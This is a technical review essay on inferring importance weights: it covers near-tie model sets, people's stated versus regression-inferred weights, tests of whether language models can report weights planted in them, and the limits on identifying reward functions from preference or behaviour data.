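In *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, Liu and Lodi (2026) studied sparse linear models, which may use only a small number of the available inputs. Their program divides the possible combinations of inputs into groups and discards a group once it can prove that no model in it could beat the best one found so far. To collect models that fit almost as well as the best one, the program discards a group only when it can prove that every model in it falls outside the tolerance.

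In one simulation, Liu and Lodi created 1,000 cases with 1,000 inputs arranged in a row, each correlated at 0.9 with its neighbours. Only ten widely spaced inputs affected the outcome, and all ten had the same true weight. They collected the best 1,000 models that used at most ten inputs and scored within 10 per cent of the best. The inputs these models used most often were the true ones, except that input 599 appeared in place of its neighbour, input 600.

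Input 599 had a true weight of zero, but it predicted the outcome because it correlated 0.9 with input 600, which did have an effect. Someone who treated the selected inputs as causes would have tried to change the wrong one. The two inputs had similar importance scores, which Liu and Lodi took as a sign that they were nearly interchangeable. Similar scores are a useful warning, but they can't show which input has the effect. A larger sample could, because the inputs aren't perfectly correlated.

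Liu and Lodi measured an input's importance by deleting its term from each model and recording the rise in error, and they reported the smallest and largest rises. Such ranges may be too narrow for two reasons. First, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten inputs from 1,000, so a list of 1,000 models may be a tiny part of the near-tie set. Second, the list includes only the best-fitting model for each combination of inputs. It leaves out models that use the same inputs with different weights and predict almost as well, which are the models that a flat maximum produces.

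### Searching more than one class of model

A near-tie set contains only models from the class the analyst searched. If that class was decision trees, a finding that "every good model uses this input" may not hold for other kinds of model. Ewald and colleagues therefore searched several classes together, including single trees, linear models, neural networks and boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees. They compared every model with the best one from any class, using a tolerance of 5 per cent.

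On two of the datasets the researchers examined most closely, one about breast cancer and one about evaluating cars, none of the trees from a leading method for finding the best small decision tree came close enough to the best model overall to enter the set. An analyst who had searched only those trees would have found many near-ties and calculated a range of importance for each input, but all of those trees would have predicted noticeably worse than the best model of another type.

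The model classes performed more similarly on the Compas data, and every class had at least one model in the set. Ewald and colleagues shuffled each input ten times per model and scaled the results so that the most important input in each model scored 1. One yes-or-no input based on the number of prior offences scored close to 0 or close to 1 in most of the small trees, but between 0.25 and 0.6 in most models in the broader set. A likely reason is that several inputs record different cutoffs for the same number of offences. A small tree can test only a few inputs, so it tends to rely on one cutoff and ignore the others, while a larger model can rely on several.

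If the set keeps all its earlier members, adding a class of models can widen the range of importance but not narrow it. However, the new class can contain a better model, which lowers the permitted error and removes models that previously qualified. The range can then move or shrink.

The shape of a distribution depends on the search even more than its range does. The Compas set contained 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks and 33 trees from another standard tree-building method. These numbers partly reflect which settings the search tried for each class, so they don't show that boosted trees are more likely to describe the data correctly. Lists of trees can also include trees with an extra question whose answer doesn't change the prediction, which increases the count without adding a different way to predict. Ewald and colleagues did not test how the tolerance affects the mix of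 classes, but they note that a very small tolerance may leave only one class in the set.

### Variables that nobody measured

Searching every class would still leave out models that use information missing from the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* gives an example using data on 10,459 credit applicants, where the task is to predict who will repay. The share of a person's accounts that carried a balance appeared important when it was the only input, but its range of importance included zero after the analysts added other inputs. A risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies remained important in every near-best model. But the dataset doesn't include income, which might make the risk score unnecessary too.

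The paper's method puts limits on an input's importance without measuring the missing variable. Suppose that variable is income, which is either high or low. One rule best predicts repayment from the recorded inputs among high earners, and another does so among low earners. The analyst knows neither rule. But if each would predict reasonably well for the whole population, both belong to a near-tie set with a large enough tolerance, so the range of importance across that set includes the input's importance under each rule. The method then widens the range to allow for sampling error and for differences in the data between high and low earners.

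For the credit data, the best small tree was wrong about 29 per cent of applicants. When the analysts allowed errors of up to 32 per cent, the range for the risk score's importance reached zero, even if they assumed that importance didn't differ between the hidden groups. The calculation shows that a missing variable of modest strength could make the score unnecessary, but finding out whether such a variable exists would require data on income or another candidate. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that other features could easily replace the risk score.

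The researchers tested the method on data where they knew the true importance. They split each of four datasets in half, generated the outcomes in each half with a different tree, and hid which half each case came from. The method's ranges contained the true importance in at least 80 per cent of trials, as intended, while ranges without all the adjustments often missed it. The researchers gave the method the correct values for how well the hidden rules predict and how much importance differs between groups. An analyst with real data has to guess both, and a guess that is too low can make the range too narrow.

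### The same prediction from different evidence

Neural networks have far too many possible weight settings for anyone to list every near-tie. Apicella and colleagues instead trained the same network 100 times for each condition they studied and kept the versions whose accuracy was within a set tolerance of the best one. They used ten tolerances, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. This gives only a sample of the near-ties, because it leaves out networks that the training procedure didn't happen to reach.

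They separated three sources of randomness in training: the network's starting weights, the order in which it receives the training data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to make it less dependent on any one of them. They varied one source at a time while fixing the other two, and in a further condition they varied all three.

The number of near-ties is a poor guide to how much the tied networks differ. Changing the starting weights often gave fewer near-ties but more disagreement about individual cases, while changing the data order or the dropout pattern tended to give more near-ties with more similar predictions. More networks come close to the best one when accuracies are less spread out. On a dataset of spoken letters, for example, networks trained on batches of 32 examples had accuracies with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across different starting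 weights and 0.9 across different dropout patterns.

The researchers also compared pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same case. They used four methods to score how much each input contributed to the answer, then counted how many of the top-scoring inputs the two networks shared. Networks with similar accuracy could rely on different inputs. On datasets of tabular measurements, networks with different starting weights generally shared the fewest top-scoring inputs. On images, the overlap varied less between sources of randomness.

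Even networks with nothing in common would share some inputs by chance. If each list contains a quarter of all inputs, two random lists share a quarter of their entries on average. Scoring methods can also disagree about a single network, so low overlap may partly reflect the method. Apicella and colleagues therefore treat low overlap as evidence that networks associate the same answer with different inputs, but not as proof that they work by different mechanisms.

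An accurate explanation of one trained network may not apply to another that gives the same answers, so it can't show that the task requires the inputs the first network uses. The same limit applies to inspecting a single reward model, since retraining can change its judgments.

### When all the good models agree

Agreement among models that fit almost equally well is better evidence than one model's weights. If every model within the tolerance relies on an input, then no model in that class predicts as well without it, given the other inputs in the data. But this doesn't show that changing the input would change the outcome.

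D-dimer could be important in every good model of blood clots without causing clots. Shuffling its values in a dataset changes the model's inputs but not the patients. Liu and Lodi's simulation suggests that a missing input can also mislead. If nobody had recorded input 600, the best models would probably have relied on its neighbours, 599 and 601. Neither affects the outcome, but searching every combination of the recorded inputs could not have revealed that.

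## Inferred weights compared with stated or planted ones

A list of models that predict almost equally well shows how uncertain the weights are, but not which model is right. To find that out, a researcher needs a second source of information about the weights. If a person produced the ratings, the researcher can ask that person what mattered. If a language model produced them, the researcher can train known weights into it beforehand and check whether a regression recovers them.

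### Asking the judge

In a method called policy capturing, a judge rates many cases described by the same attributes, and a researcher regresses the ratings on the attributes. The coefficients are the inferred weights. The judge also states how important each attribute was, and the researcher compares the two sets of weights. Hoffman had judges state importance by dividing 100 points among the attributes, so nobody had to convert verbal answers into numbers.

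Two of these judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine attributes of each person. A linear model's predictions correlated 0.95 with Judge 15's ratings and 0.83 with Judge 18's. Both judges rated the same people again several days later, and their two rounds of ratings correlated 0.88 and 0.84, respectively. The model therefore matched Judge 15's ratings better than the judge's own second attempt did. Yet Judge 15's stated weights differed noticeably from the inferred ones on three of the nine attributes, while Judge 18's agreed closely.

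A model can therefore predict a judge's ratings almost perfectly and have different weights from the ones the judge states. Hoffman allowed for this by calling his models paramorphic, meaning that they reproduce only the judgments. Judge 15 may have been wrong about the weights, or the regression may have found different weights that produce nearly the same ratings.

Hoffman also studied a psychologist who judged sociability from personality scores and described an elaborate method. The psychologist said, for example, that some scores mattered only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model with these features, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. The psychologist had also overstated the importance of both pairs.

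A weighted sum can approximate many other procedures, so a close fit doesn't show that the psychologist was adding up scores. In *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2006) claim only that people can be modelled "as if" they used a linear formula. They note that people have trouble applying such a formula to more than about three pieces of information, and often switch to simpler rules that avoid trade-offs.

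### Stockbrokers, lecturers and clerical workers

By the early 1970s, many psychologists believed that people were poor at describing their own weights. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978) reviewed the evidence and concluded that this view was no longer justifiable, "if [it] ever [was]".

In a 1972 study, Paul Slovic and colleagues had stockbrokers and business students evaluate companies described by eight attributes. The average stated and inferred weights correlated at 0.79 for the students but only 0.34 for the brokers. Slovic suggested that the students had recently learned how to evaluate a stock and could still describe the steps, while the brokers did it automatically.

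The explanation is plausible, but each correlation rests on only eight pairs of numbers. If we treat the attributes as a random sample, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.8, and a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value from 0.2 to nearly 1. If the two groups' true correlations were equal, a difference this large would still arise about a quarter of the time. Averages can also hide individual errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

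In Permut's 1973 study, fourteen people ranked ten qualities of an instructor by importance and rated hypothetical instructors. The correlation between a person's ranking and the order of the weights inferred by regression from their ratings averaged 0.55 but ranged from −0.13 to 0.84. John and Edwards were suspicious of the regressions because some qualities that presumably make an instructor better got negative weights. The negative weights could have come from correlations between the qualities, which Permut did not report.

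Overlap also makes it unclear which statistic a researcher should compare with the stated weights. Suppose a student rates lecturers on fairness, enthusiasm and humour. Enthusiasm and humour correlate at 0.8, and neither correlates with fairness. The table uses invented numbers to show four common measures of importance for the same ratings.

| Measure of importance | Fairness | Enthusiasm | Humour |
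|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised weight | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with the ratings | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Hoffman's relative weight | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| Loss of explained variance if dropped | 25 points | 6 points | 6 points |

Fairness ranks first by its weight and by the loss from dropping it, but last by the other two measures. Whether a student is right to say that fairness matters most therefore depends on which measure the researcher chooses. If the three attributes were uncorrelated, all four measures would rank them in the same order.

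Even then, the measures would differ in how far apart they put the attributes. To find out what people mean by a weight, Brehmer and Qvarnström told them the ratio of importance between two attributes and asked them to make judgments accordingly. John and Edwards report that people matched the ratio with the slopes of their ratings (how much a rating changed when an attribute changed), not with the shares of variance. With uncorrelated, standardised attributes, slopes in a ratio of 2 to 1 produce shares of variance in a ratio of 4 to 1. A researcher who compared stated weights with shares of variance would therefore find a discrepancy even if the person's report was perfect.

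John and Edwards made a different criticism of a 1971 study by Blood, who found no relationship between stated and inferred importance among 380 clerical workers. Each worker rated five aspects of their job, such as pay, gave an overall rating and ranked the aspects by importance. Blood put each worker's five ratings in that worker's order of importance and ran the regression across all the workers. This makes sense only if a given rating means the same thing for everyone. John and Edwards doubted that an unmarried mother of four and a woman married to a rich doctor would view the same salary alike. Each worker also contributed only one case, so the study never estimated any individual's weights and couldn't test whether workers had described their own correctly.

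### Comparing scores instead of weights

John and Edwards thought it was a mistake to judge stated weights by their correlation with inferred ones. In their example, weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, although the first set gives the second attribute almost no weight and the other gives both attributes almost equal weight. They preferred to calculate a score for every case from each set of weights and compare the scores.

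That is a sensible test of whether stated weights are good enough to use, but a poor test of self-knowledge, because almost any positive weights give similar scores when attributes overlap. People could therefore do well without knowing their own weights. The test needs a baseline, which a 1975 study by Cook and Stewart included. They collected stated weights by seven methods and used them to predict people's ratings of applicants. The table gives the share of variance in those ratings that each kind of weight explained.

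| Task | Equal weights | Stated weights (average) | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial aid, three attributes | 62% | 74% | 80% |
| Graduate admission, seven attributes | 39% | 53% | 66% |

Stated weights closed about two thirds of the gap between equal weights and regression in the simpler task, and about half of it in the harder one. People evidently knew something about their own weights beyond which attributes to count. The 74 per cent looks like much stronger evidence than it is unless it is compared with the result for equal weights.

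### Designs that separate the attributes

Many of these difficulties come from overlap between attributes, which a researcher can remove by making up the cases. In a full factorial design, every level of each attribute appears equally often with every level of the others. Slovic's companies had eight attributes with two levels each, giving 256 possible combinations. The researchers used 64 of them, chosen so that they could estimate each attribute's effect separately if interactions among three or more attributes were negligible.

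To find the effect of high earnings, for example, the researcher subtracts the average rating of low-earnings companies from that of high-earnings companies. The other seven attributes are high equally often in both groups, so their effects cancel.

If two attributes correlate 0.9 in observational data, a researcher would need about five times as many cases to estimate their weights as precisely as with a factorial design. A factorial design also includes many cases that are good on one attribute and bad on the other, which show how a judge trades them off. The Slovic study used a factorial design, so overlap between attributes can't explain the low correlation for the stockbrokers.

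The researcher chooses the levels of each factor, and the inferred weight depends on the distance between them. Stated and inferred weights can therefore differ without either being wrong. A broker who says that earnings matter most may be thinking of the range among real companies, while the inferred weight reflects the two levels in the experiment.

Uncorrelated attributes are also not enough to determine the weights. Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, asked 104 students in late 2020 how likely they were to accept a COVID-19 vaccine, given its price, risks and effectiveness. Price might have a large effect because people give it a lot of weight, or because $10,000 seems far worse to them than $20. An ordinary factorial design cannot separate these explanations, because doubling the weight of price and halving the subjective value of every price leaves all the predictions unchanged.

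Birnbaum therefore also showed people each attribute alone and in pairs. If people added up the attributes, price would have the same effect however much else they knew. But 88 of the 104 students responded more to price when they saw it alone. This fits an averaging model, in which each attribute's weight is divided by the total weight of the attributes shown and the person's initial attitude. Birnbaum estimated that price has 58 per cent of the total weight when it appears alone and 21 per cent when all three attributes appear.

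Averaging makes the weights identifiable. Risk had a larger effect when paired with price than when paired with effectiveness, so effectiveness must carry more weight than price. But the best-fitting model also gave extra weight to whichever attribute was worst. The weight of effectiveness was 0.59 when it was the vaccine's weakest attribute, 0.17 when it was the strongest, and 0.38 in between, so no single weight a student might have reported could match all three.

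### People who don't use a weighted sum

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the older research misjudged people by assuming that everyone uses a weighted sum. Suppose someone picks the home in the better location and considers size only if the locations are equally good. If locations rarely tie, a regression will give size a weight near zero, even though the person can truthfully say that size is the second most important attribute.

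Morris and colleagues asked participants to make 100 choices between two options with nine attributes and then report their weights and method. For each participant, they compared a weighted sum with six simpler procedures and took the weights from whichever fitted the choices best. Only 40 per cent of participants used the full weighted sum.

Reported and inferred weights agreed well. Within participants, their correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of hypothetical homes, and 0.57 in a study of real films. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Outside observers who saw all of a participant's choices described the participant's decision process less accurately than the participant did, so participants probably did more than infer their weights from their own behaviour.

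The regression may partly explain the lower figure for films. The researchers could vary the size and kitchen of an imaginary home independently, but real films with good plots often have good dialogue too.

Participants were much less accurate about their method. The standardised slope relating reported use of a shortcut to its estimated use was only 0.22 to 0.27. This may be partly because it is hard to identify a method from 100 choices. Still, someone who gives accurate weights may be unable to say how they combined them.

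### Planting weights in a language model

Nobody can look up a person's true weights, but researchers can choose the weights that a language model learns. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in four steps:

1. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. For each character they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, one for each attribute.
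2. They worked out which of two options each character would choose, and trained the models on 50 such choices per character. The weights never appeared in the training data.
3. They had the models make 50 new choices for each character, and inferred the weights by logistic regression, which relates the probability of a choice to the differences between the options.
4. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and averaged ten answers.

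The researchers then trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations.

| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and inferred | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Inferred and reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Inferred and reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Inferred and reported, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

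Because the weights were random, the trained models' reports can't be explained as repeating common preferences, an explanation that is hard to rule out with people. A person who claims to prefer a large home may be repeating what most people prefer, but Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo as a large one. The original models, which could rely only on common sense, gave reports almost unrelated to the inferred weights. The trained models also couldn't consult their earlier choices, because those were in other conversations.

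Planted weights also help show whether a mismatch between inferred and reported weights comes from the regression or from the reports. The inferred weights were close to the planted ones, so the regression recovered most of what the researchers had planted. Training the models to report better raised the agreement between inferred and reported weights from 0.54 to 0.74, which could not have happened if regression errors had been holding it at 0.54. Much of the original gap therefore came from the reports.

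The models may still have had the information. Each planted weight applied to an attribute rescaled from its lowest value to its highest, but the question asked only how heavily the model had weighted the attribute. Training on correct answers may have taught the models what the numbers meant. It also improved their reports about preferences the researchers had not planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, which fits either explanation.

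### Good choices with bad reports

Later work found that a model can learn to choose well long before it can describe its weights. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They drew the attribute values at random, so the attributes were uncorrelated. For an early version of the largest model, the weights inferred from its choices correlated 0.82 with the planted ones, but the weights it reported correlated only 0.25 with the inferred ones. After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83.

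Models of every size learned to choose about equally well, but only the largest reported its new weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their own choices, and the researchers could not explain why. In these cases the inferred weights agreed with the planted ones, so the mismatch is clear evidence that the reports were wrong.

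Before this training, most of the Qwen3 models described their preferences better than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training changed the choices, but the reports did not change to match. A report that was accurate for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

Even an accurate report might not come from the process that makes the choices. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls but note that the models may be recalling stored facts about themselves instead of monitoring a decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility too.

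Atkinson and colleagues trained small sets of extra weights for new characters, on top of either the early or the late version, and estimated how much each part of these weights contributed to choices and to reports. On a measure where 1 means the same parts contribute in the same proportions, models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. This suggests that accurate reports share more of their causes with the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so a low score can't show that a particular model's report is wrong.

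### When stated and inferred weights disagree

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true weights, so a researcher has to check each side of a mismatch separately. To check the regression, the researcher can split the cases in half, infer the weights from each half and see whether they agree. Noise in the inferred weights limits how closely even a perfect report can match them. If the inferred weights have a reliability of 0.5, meaning that two sets estimated from separate samples of the same size would correlate 0.5, a completely accurate report will correlate only about 0.7 with them.

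*JudgeProfile* (2026) reports this check for language models that judge other models' answers. The inferred weights had reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99, so noise could lower the correlations between judges only slightly. Weights from different judges correlated 0.61 on average, and correcting for noise would raise this only to about 0.64, so the judges' inferred weights really did differ. The paper nevertheless treats the weights as a description of each judge's behaviour, not of its internal computation. High reliability doesn't rule out a wrong formula or a missing attribute, because both halves of the data would share the same fault.

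Later behaviour can sometimes show which set of weights is better. John and Edwards describe a 1971 study in which Huber, Daneshgar and Ford used regression to infer job seekers' weights from their ratings of job descriptions, asked them for their weights directly, and then checked which jobs they took. Among 15 experienced job seekers, the stated weights gave the top rank to the job the person took in 10 cases, and the regression weights did so in 7. Among 15 inexperienced job seekers, the stated weights did so in 8 cases and the regression weights in 2.

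For the inexperienced group, the regression weights appear to have been less reliable than the stated ones. The regression's predictions correlated only 0.41 with their ratings, compared with 0.80 for the experienced group, while stated weights did about equally well in both groups (0.67 and 0.62). The inexperienced job seekers' ratings may have been too erratic to reveal their weights, even though they could say fairly well what they wanted. This is modest evidence, because the study had so few people and some of them couldn't get the job they preferred. But a researcher who assumed the regression was correct would have concluded that these people had misreported their priorities.

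## What preference data can and cannot fix about a reward function

More preference data reduces the errors that come from small samples and erratic judges. But when two reward functions imply exactly the same choices, rather than nearly the same ones, no amount of data can show which is right.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats a data source as a function that turns the true reward function into observations. Reward functions that would produce the same observations form a group, and unlimited data can at best identify the group containing the true one. That may be enough for some purposes, because reward functions in the same group can lead to the same actions even when their weights are very different.

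### Unknown baselines and scales

Adding the same number to every score changes no Bradley-Terry probability. Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the added amount can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, proves that r and r′ imply the same preferences whenever

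r′(prompt, response) = r(prompt, response) + f(prompt)

for any function f. The two also lead to the same optimal chatbot under the usual training objective, which favours high scores and penalises moving away from the starting model.

Scores for responses to different prompts are therefore not comparable. If a reward model gives 5 points to an answer about medicine and 2 points to a poem, another model that gives them 1 and 8 could fit every comparison equally well. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) points out that comparisons do identify the difference in score between responses to the same prompt. In a linear model, comparisons therefore can't determine the weight on an attribute that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic.

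The size of the differences raises another problem, because annotators vary in how consistently they choose the better response. A more general version of the model includes a number β for their consistency:

probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−β(score of A − score of B))

If annotators choose A 88 per cent of the time, A's reward could be two points higher with a β of 1, or one point higher with a β of 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers can't identify β without a calibration reward function, so they must already know some of the rewards. Training a chatbot directly on comparisons doesn't avoid the problem. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), the data identify only the ratio between the penalty for moving away from the starting model and the scale of the annotators' noise.

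This makes it hard to compare weights between groups. Suppose experts' choices give weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for politeness, and crowd workers' choices give 1 and 0.5. The crowd workers may care half as much about both qualities, or they may care as much as the experts but choose less consistently. Economists who study consumer choices face the same difficulty. *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, by Davis, Burton and Kragt, uses two experiments to show that when a model lets the amount of noise vary, the reported weights depend on arbitrary decisions about how to set the scale.

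*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that attaching a known margin to each comparison fixes the scale only if no set of scores could reproduce all the margins. For example, margins of 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C match scores of 2, 1 and 0, so the scale stays unknown. If the margin between A and C were 1 instead, no scores would match, and the scale would become identifiable.

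Even the sign of a reward depends on an assumption about the annotators. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each annotator a trust value, which multiplies the difference in scores between two options and is negative for someone who systematically picks the worse one. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same, so the method has to assume that most annotators are reliable. In simulations where this was true, it found the correct sign about 99 per cent of the time.

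### Which comparisons determine the weights

For a linear reward, comparisons may or may not determine the weights, depending on which responses people compare. Take the formula

r = 2h + l

where h is the number of helpful sentences in a response and l is its total length in sentences. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, prove that comparisons identify the weights if and only if the differences in attributes span the whole space. With two attributes, this requires at least two comparisons whose differences are not proportional to each other. The result takes the noise scale as known; otherwise the comparisons determine the weights only up to a common multiple.

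The condition fails if every extra sentence in the dataset is helpful. Any two responses then differ in helpfulness by as much as they differ in length, so the predicted choices depend only on the sum of the two weights. For example, 2h + l, 3h, 3l and 5h − 2l all predict the same probabilities because their weights sum to 3.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly the number of comparisons needed grows with the number of attributes. It infers the weights a person gives to different measures of quality and uses them to blend AI models that each specialise in one measure. Summarising radiology reports, one of its tasks, has 29 measures. Because the weights must add up to one, they can vary in 28 independent directions, and each comparison gives direct information about at most one. Ten comparisons therefore give no direct information about at least 18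 directions.

Shen and colleagues fill the gaps in the preference data with a prior, a set of starting assumptions that treats all the measures alike. In simulations across three tasks, their 90 per cent intervals contained the true value (a weight divided by the noise scale) 89 per cent of the time after only ten comparisons. But the simulations drew the true weights from the same prior, so the intervals could be reliable even in directions the comparisons gave no information about. The inferred weights still improved on equal weights. With 100 comparisons from each simulated person, radiology models blended using the inferred weights beat an equal-weight blend in 92 per cent of the contests that had a clear winner.

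### Why errors can be informative

An annotator who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the weights than one who never does. Consider the formula r = 2h + l again, with β equal to 1, and two comparisons:

- Response A has one more helpful sentence than B but is one sentence shorter. Its lead is 2 − 1 = 1 point, so annotators choose it 73 per cent of the time.
- Response C has one more helpful sentence than D but is three sentences shorter. It trails by one point, so annotators choose it 27 per cent of the time.

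A researcher who doesn't know the weights can call them a and b. The two percentages give the equations a − b = 1 and a − 3b = −1, and the only solution is a = 2 and b = 1. If β were unknown, the researcher could still conclude that a is twice b.

An annotator who never made mistakes would always choose A and always choose D. These answers show only that a is greater than b and less than 3b, so a helpful sentence could be worth anything between one and three sentences of length. Asking the same questions again would produce the same answers.

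In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe how each noiseless answer cuts the space of possible weights with a plane through the origin and eliminates everything on one side. The remaining region contains all the weights that agree with the answers so far. Shi and Knox propose inventing pairs of outcomes whose comparison would cut this region roughly in half. Repeating this can make the region as small as a researcher wants. A fixed collection of responses provides only a limited number of cuts, so a whole region of weights usually remains.

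Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than noiseless ones in this way, but caution that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If annotators' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry curve, a researcher who uses that curve to convert percentages into points will get the wrong sizes.

### Different weights with identical scores

Comparisons can determine the weights on a chosen set of attributes, but the analyst still has to choose the attributes. Suppose the analyst replaces length with padding, defined as m = l − h, the number of sentences that are not helpful. Length is then h + m, and the reward becomes

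r = 2h + (h + m) = 3h + m

The weight on helpful sentences has risen from 2 to 3, but every response gets the same score as before. For example, a response with four helpful sentences and six sentences of padding scores 18 under either formula. The analyst could also describe responses by their length and padding, which gives a third version of the formula.

| Attributes in the formula | Weight on helpful sentences | Weight on length | Weight on padding |
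|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful sentences and length | 2 | 1 | – |
| Helpful sentences and padding | 3 | – | 1 |
| Length and padding | – | 3 | −2 |

Padding has a positive weight in the second formula and a negative weight in the third, and both weights are correct. Adding a sentence of padding to a response raises its score by 1, while replacing a helpful sentence with padding lowers it by 2. Whether padding raises or lowers the score therefore depends on what else stays the same.

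The same thing can happen to any number of attributes at once. If A is an invertible matrix, meaning that its effect can be undone, the scores stay the same when

new attributes = A × old attributes

new weights = (A⁻¹)′ × old weights

This matters a great deal for the value head of a reward model because the individual activations it weights, unlike named attributes, need not have a meaning that people can check. With a suitable choice of A, the value head's weights can become any list of numbers except all zeros. For example, all 4,096 activations could have equal weight, or a single activation could have all the weight, with no change in any score.

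This works only if the rest of the network can produce the new activations. An extra linear layer just before the value head always makes this possible, but without one, a particular design may not allow every change. All of these arrangements predict the same choices, so preference data give no reason to favour one over another. Which activation has the largest weight may therefore depend only on how the network happens to store its information.

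Labelling features with a sparse autoencoder doesn't remove this problem, because the weights still depend on which features the autoencoder finds. If a second autoencoder found "padding" where the first found "length", "helpfulness" could have a different weight even though the reward model is the same.

### Reward models that also learn disagreement

Some reward models predict how much people's opinions of a response vary, as well as its average score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that this makes the reward less identifiable. In their model, the value of each response follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s, both of which the network learns. The probability that people prefer the first of two responses is

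Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves this probability unchanged. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 imply that 76 per cent of choices favour the first response, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

When people compare only responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ between prompts, so a larger learned standard deviation on one prompt than on another is not evidence that people disagree more about it. Allowing the noise in different responses to be correlated creates a similar ambiguity. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that infinitely many combinations of average rewards and correlations can produce the same pairwise probabilities.

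Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two anchors, which are fixed thresholds of quality. People or models compare responses and also judge whether each response exceeds each threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the lower one 84 per cent of the time and the higher one 50 per cent of the time, the mean and standard deviation of its quality must both be 1. In a simulation, the model with anchors recovered the mean and standard deviation, while models trained only on preferences did not.

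In practice, Fang and colleagues create the anchor labels from the scores of another reward model or a language model judge. The anchors then fix the new model's units to those of that scorer, and any bias in the scores will also affect the new model's means and standard deviations.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour over time

Researchers can also infer rewards by watching what people or machines do. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the standard versions of the two are the same model. In both, an agent moves from state to state, receives a reward at each step and discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step.

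One way to change such a reward without affecting behaviour is potential shaping. The researcher assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to every state, with zero for final states, and changes the reward for each step to

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues with proving in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. For example, suppose a robot starts in room A and can leave a building only through room B. It gets 10 points for leaving, and γ is 0.9. If room B has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of zero, the rewards change as follows.

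| Move | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 0 | 4.5 |
| From B back to A | 0 | −5 |
| From B to the exit | 10 | 5 |

Leaving by the direct route is worth 9 points under both rewards, and going back to room A once before leaving is worth 7.29 under both. Along any route, the potential the robot gains on entering a room cancels when it leaves. Nothing the robot does could confirm that it likes reaching room B almost as much as leaving the building, though someone who read the new rewards might conclude this.

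van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, describe the full range of possibilities for an agent that usually, but not always, chooses the better action. If rewards depend on the current state and action, and the noise scale is fixed, any two rewards that explain the same behaviour differ only by a potential. One of these rewards is simply the logarithm of the probability of each action. Under that reward, the robot has no interest in leaving and gets more points for the moves it makes more often. Its behaviour in this building can't show whether it has a goal or only a habit.

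Economists often choose among the possible rewards by assuming the reward for one action in every state, such as zero for doing nothing. Kang traces this approach to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002. It gives a unique answer, but a wrong assumption gives a wrong answer that fits the behaviour just as well. Observing more than one agent can provide evidence in place of an assumption. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which two experts with the same reward, who differ for instance in how much they discount the future, reveal that reward up to an added constant.

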